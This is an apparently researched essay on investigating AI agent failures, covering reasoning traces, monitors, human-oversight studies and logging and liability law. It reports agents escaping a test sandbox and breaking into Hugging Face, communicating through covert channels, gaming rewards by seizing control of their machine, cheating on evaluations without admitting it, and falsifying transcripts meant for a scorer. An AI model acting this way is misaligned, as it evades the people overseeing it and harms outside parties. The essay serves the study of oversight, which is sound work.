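Rombaut and colleagues also compared the reconstructions with reasoning that a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote itself. A language model judged the two explanations equivalent for 69.1% of the 307 questions that Qwen3-8B answered the same way with and without written reasoning. The researchers suggest that some mismatches may arise because Qwen3-8B's own reasoning is unfaithful. But if that reasoning can be unfaithful, a match would not prove the reconstruction right.

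A reconstruction can show that a line of reasoning leads from the input to the output. The masking test adds evidence about which parts of the prompt influenced the output. If hiding the supplier's email changed the account number that the invoice agent saved, the company would have good evidence that the email mattered. It still would not know whether the agent mistook the email for the supplier file or distinguished the two and relied on the email anyway. Running the test also requires the exact prompt and access to the model.

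### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment. Instead, they exploited an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages, reached the internet and broke into parts of the AI hosting platform Hugging Face to look for solutions to their test.

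According to OpenAI's technical report, investigators uncovered the incident through security alerts and matching credentials, not through the agents' reasoning. On 27 June, before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents using the package server as an improvised message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Another alert on 19 July led to a wider investigation. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after discovering the attack, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's server.

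The recorded reasoning helped explain how the behaviour had developed. During training in May, an agent could not reach a file it needed. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note on the package server asking for it. The next day, an agent that needed the same file reasoned that the exercise might have come from Hugging Face and searched there. A log of actions would include the note and the search, but the reasoning showed how they were connected to the task.

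After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased during training that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gained full control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. The review also found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

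Investigators could not have learned this training history from records of the July attack alone. But OpenAI does not report how many of the same cases it could have found from actions alone, so how much the reasoning helped is unknown. Investigators also knew by then what to look for. The training records make it plausible that rewards encouraged the behaviour, but OpenAI did not report testing this by retraining the model without those rewards.

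The agents' messages suggested another cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. OpenAI concludes that impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents combined to cause the incident. Searching for one decisive step works poorly in such a case, because changing any of several conditions might have prevented the incident. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in FALAT, which assumes that a small number of steps caused the failure.

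OpenAI has since begun to examine its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### How the UK institute found cheating

AISI looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where models have to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that is not the target.

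A language model read the full reasoning and actions from each run and marked suspected cheating. AISI refined this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases that people had identified to estimate how much cheating it missed. Staff also review transcripts by hand before AISI publishes results about a model's abilities. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs, and the reported rates are minimums because the monitor may have missed cases.

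One case triggered a security alert. AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information.

The models often did not discuss the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action the monitor flagged. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

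OpenAI's investigation gives a more favourable picture of written reasoning. When its models tried to trick automated graders, for example by tampering with their outputs, they were "highly explicit" about it in their reasoning. The kind of behaviour studied may explain the difference, since misleading a grader takes more planning than looking up a solution. The two organisations also studied different sets of models and runs, and OpenAI could count only the attempts it found.

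### Why investigations may get harder

In *Loss of Oversight*, a report published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI examined how these sources of evidence could weaken. They reviewed the research literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities. They conclude that current methods for auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems depend on properties that are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

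In a summary of the report, Taylor writes that the team identified more than twenty ways this could happen. Written reasoning is currently the most informative source for monitoring, but it is under significant pressure. Obviously harmful actions provide a minimum level of evidence, but actions are less useful in a case like step 3 of the invoice run, where the agent only saves a number.

Changes to memory could also make failures harder to trace. If the invoice agent stored the account number in a vector instead of text, an investigator might not be able to read what it had saved or find out where the number came from. Some future models may also keep updating their weights between sessions. Rerunning the failed step would then test a different model from the one that made the mistake, unless the company had saved the earlier version.

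The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. The report recommends that developers track and publish changes in the properties that oversight depends on, and design systems to preserve those properties. It also recommends investing in newer methods, such as reading activations, which are not yet mature enough to replace readable records.

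## Who is allowed to see the reasoning and whether seeing it helps

Developers of the leading closed models usually show customers a summary of the model's reasoning and keep the full text to themselves. Giving people access does not guarantee better supervision, because those who can see an agent's plan or trace still miss many of its errors.

### How raw reasoning became a summary

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and set the pattern of showing users only a model-written summary of that reasoning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) did include a few full chains of thought as examples.

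Anthropic and Google were more open at first. Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw reasoning in February 2025, and Google showed Gemini 2.5's raw reasoning in its developer tool. Both switched to summaries in May 2025, although Anthropic let some customers apply for the full text. Developers' software may also receive the reasoning in encrypted form, as in Codex. Companies that run an open-weight model on their own machines can still record everything it writes.

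Suppose the invoice agent decides to trust an email about a new bank account. The company's log could contain any of the following.

| What the company receives | What the log might contain |
|---|---|
| Raw text | "The account differs from the one on file, but the email explains the change, so I'll pay" |
| Summary | "Reviewed the invoice and the bank details" |
| Encrypted item | A block of characters that only the provider can open |
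| Nothing | Tool calls and the closing message |

The summary in this example is true, but it omits the one fact the clerk needs. Summaries can also be missing altogether, as the AI Security Institute found when it tested GPT-6 Astra on long tasks.

### Why developers hold the text back

OpenAI said in 2024 that it had considered user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning when deciding whether to show users its models' reasoning. Monitoring is useful only if the text shows the model's thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI decided not to train the chain of thought to follow its content policies or to please users. It also did not want users to see reasoning that it had not trained in this way.

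As Korbak and colleagues note, reasoning that nobody trains directly may reveal an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. This is a good reason not to train the reasoning, but a weaker reason to hide it, because a developer could publish the text and still leave it out of training. The risk is that customers who read rude or alarming passages may complain, and the developer may then want to clean them up.

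The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interprets "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their own models on o1's reasoning. That concern justifies withholding the reasoning from the public, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the reasoning from one failed run from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

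Willison was unhappy with the decision because, as a developer, he wants to know how a model handled his prompt. Without the reasoning, an engineer investigating the invoice agent can't easily tell whether it overlooked an instruction or read the instruction and made an exception. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the reasoning has disadvantages. It tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer, but an engineer looking for a fault may need to see the bad ideas.

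### An early result with a simple formula

Some of the best-known evidence that transparency can backfire predates language-model agents. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a simple formula based on either two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its output, but the predictions were the same.

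Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw the inner workings were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as a far too high price for a small apartment with an unusual number of bathrooms. The researchers thought the likely cause was information overload, since people studying the formula had less attention left for the odd apartment.

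The formula had at most eight features, whereas an agent's trace can run to thousands of words. A trace also contains arguments for what the agent did, which could help a reader find a mistake or make the reader less likely to look for one.

### Approving a plausible plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people supervise an agent that shows its plan. The 248 participants each worked through six simulated tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into an action. One group only watched, one could edit the plan, one could approve or change each action, and one could do both.

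The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan, and counted an answer as right if the participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The table gives the range across the four groups and how often the task ended correctly.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who judged the plan rightly | Correct result, watching only | Correct result, editing and approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
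| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Correct | 80–97% | 95% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Correct | 82–90% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% | 22% |

Most people trusted the plans whether or not they were sound, and He and colleagues think plausible wording misled them. But a plan counted as flawed if it lacked a single detail. The flawed plan for the credit card payment still led to the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was less of a mistake than the low score suggests.

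Letting people intervene helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. A few participants fixed this by editing the plan. But people also edited plans that were already correct, and the average quality of the alarm plan fell from 5 out of 5 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in another.

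In the Japan task, the plan was fine, but the agent then chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. Reviewing the plan could not have caught this error because the agent had not made it yet. Participants who could only approve or change actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Similarly, a clerk who approves an invoice agent's plan to "check the bank details, then pay" has not yet seen which bank details the agent will use.

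Across all tasks, people who could both edit and approve got the right result 56% of the time, compared with 54% for those who only watched, but they reported a heavier mental load. Participants who were more familiar with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether to trust the result.

All four groups saw the plan, so the study measures the effect of control and doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse with the plan hidden. The study's agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model by 2025. A newer agent would make fewer errors, but its flawed plans might be more convincing.

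### Checking a finished trace

Many people will let an agent work alone and look at the result afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of this situation with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used the ordinary display, which lists the agent's actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website but trusted it anyway. In a food-ordering task, the participant believed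 the log, which showed that the agent had added three items to the cart, when the cart contained only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a version with citations linked the answer to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted |
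|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | 39% | 92% |
| Answer with citations | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The flowchart probably made this worse because it showed a sensible sequence of steps, like the invoice agent's "read invoice, check bank details, pay", without showing whether the agent had done each one properly. The differences between the summaries are only preliminary evidence, because each summary was used with different tasks, and some may have been harder.

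In the invoice case, the specification has the advantage that it can list an assumption such as "the email is proof of the new account", which a list of actions would leave implicit. But participants found it confusing to read requirements without a description of what happened in the run, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other summaries.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Participants judged four results with the new display and four with the old one. They were right in 37 of 48 cases with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, which is no meaningful difference. When they rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new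 display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

The display had a row of green check marks based on the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met in the trace also got a check mark. This may explain some of the misplaced confidence. With 12 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. An employee with forty invoices to check would be less likely to redo the work.

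### The errors that readers miss

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured which kinds of error people notice in written reasoning. Each of the 800 online participants saw one picture, a described situation, and a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some chains of thought intact and put one type of error into each of the others. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system.

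| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Guan and colleagues score automated monitors by multiplying the true-positive rate by the true-negative rate. By the same measure, these readers score 0.58 for contradictions (0.690 × 0.845) and 0.33 for omissions, so people reading for omissions did only a little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing.

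Omissions, such as a skipped bank check, are hard to notice because the remaining text can still be true and coherent. They were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six models.

Confident words such as "clearly" and "without doubt" also reduced readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. They had almost no effect on how much people said they trusted the system, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the problem. People who agreed with the verdict were also less likely to report a flaw.

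Park and colleagues gave the same examples to models. The models caught contradictions and invented details with high accuracy, but they too were far less reliable at catching omissions. An automated monitor can read every trace without fatigue, but if it looks for the same things as a clerk, it may miss the same skipped check. A fixed rule that blocks any payment without a bank lookup would work better here than a second reader, human or automated.

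Moral judgements have no agreed right answer, and the participants could not look anything up. A clerk who has the supplier file open should do better. But the clerk has to decide to open it, and the next group of studies finds a problem with that decision.

### Knowing when to look

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily found the defects that caused a failed check but often missed the others, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

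Earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI help explain this. Several said they stopped checking once a system had done well for a while. One went through an agent's work only when something was not working. Another said an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Dissanayake and colleagues also point out that people can keep prompting and approving without thinking about the content, so a record of many approvals is poor evidence of careful review.

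Professional developers take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking. It also cites a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents. The choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them.

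These shortcuts are reasonable when an agent is usually right, because nobody can read everything. But a silent failure gives people no signal to start reading. One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the agent's. The clerk could enter the account number from the supplier file before seeing the one the agent proposes to pay. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which this kind of design reduced overreliance on AI advice, but people liked and trusted it less than designs that just showed the recommendation. A company could require this step only for payments where the account is new or the amount is large.

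Another remedy is to have a program read the reasoning first and alert a person when something looks wrong. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitor for written reasoning was not running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate, made in hindsight, that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Still, the agents had written readable text, but no person or program with the authority to stop them was reading it.

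None of the agent studies above compares people who can see the reasoning with people who cannot, using the same agent and task. They show that people miss many errors with current displays, but not that people would do equally well without a display. The 2021 experiments made that comparison, but with a price formula rather than an agent.

### The accountability argument

Even if users seldom catch errors by reading a trace, a court or regulator may need the trace later. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems undermine accountability when nobody can monitor them. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, they cite several incidents from 2026. OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

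The false tip shows why an agent's reasoning can matter legally. The message proves what the agent did, but not whether it thought the police address was part of an exercise or knew the address was real and sent the tip anyway. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would want to know which, because the first would point to a badly designed test and the second to a dangerous model.

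A court can hold a company liable for what its AI system says without needing to see the system's reasoning. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

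Under American negligence law, a company is generally liable only for harm it could have foreseen. A developer might argue that it could not foresee an injury because the agent caused it in a new or obscure way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that accepting this defence would put responsibility in the wrong place. If courts agree, a developer would gain little legal advantage by building a system that nobody can interpret.

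Courts can also shift the burden of proof. The EU's revised product liability directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if its maker fails to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It protects individuals, so a manufacturer that lost 4,200 euros could not rely on it.

This reply works well when there is one obvious defendant and the aim is to compensate the victim. It works less well when several companies share the blame. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the manufacturer may blame the firm that built the agent, which may blame the company that supplies the model. Only the model's supplier can decrypt the reasoning, so one party to the dispute controls the best evidence. Holding a company liable also does not show what to fix. O'Keefe and Winter's concern therefore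 remains strongest for dividing responsibility and preventing a repeat.

### What the law requires in logs

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, track the system's performance after release, and monitor its operation. Providers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

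The Act does not mention chains of thought, so a log of inputs, tool calls and results might satisfy it even if the reasoning is encrypted or absent. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, so an agent that only pays supplier invoices would probably fall outside these rules. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties for most high-risk uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

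The Act also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough, since participants in the coding study felt attentive while they missed defects.

American state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents, but according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), they do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep. A company could therefore report an incident on time and have no evidence left for an investigator to examine.

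A log can also be inaccurate. When METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face incident, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Henry reports METR's finding that the agents had looked for ways to alter or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. An operator who wants to rely on a log as evidence therefore has to store it where the agent cannot change it.
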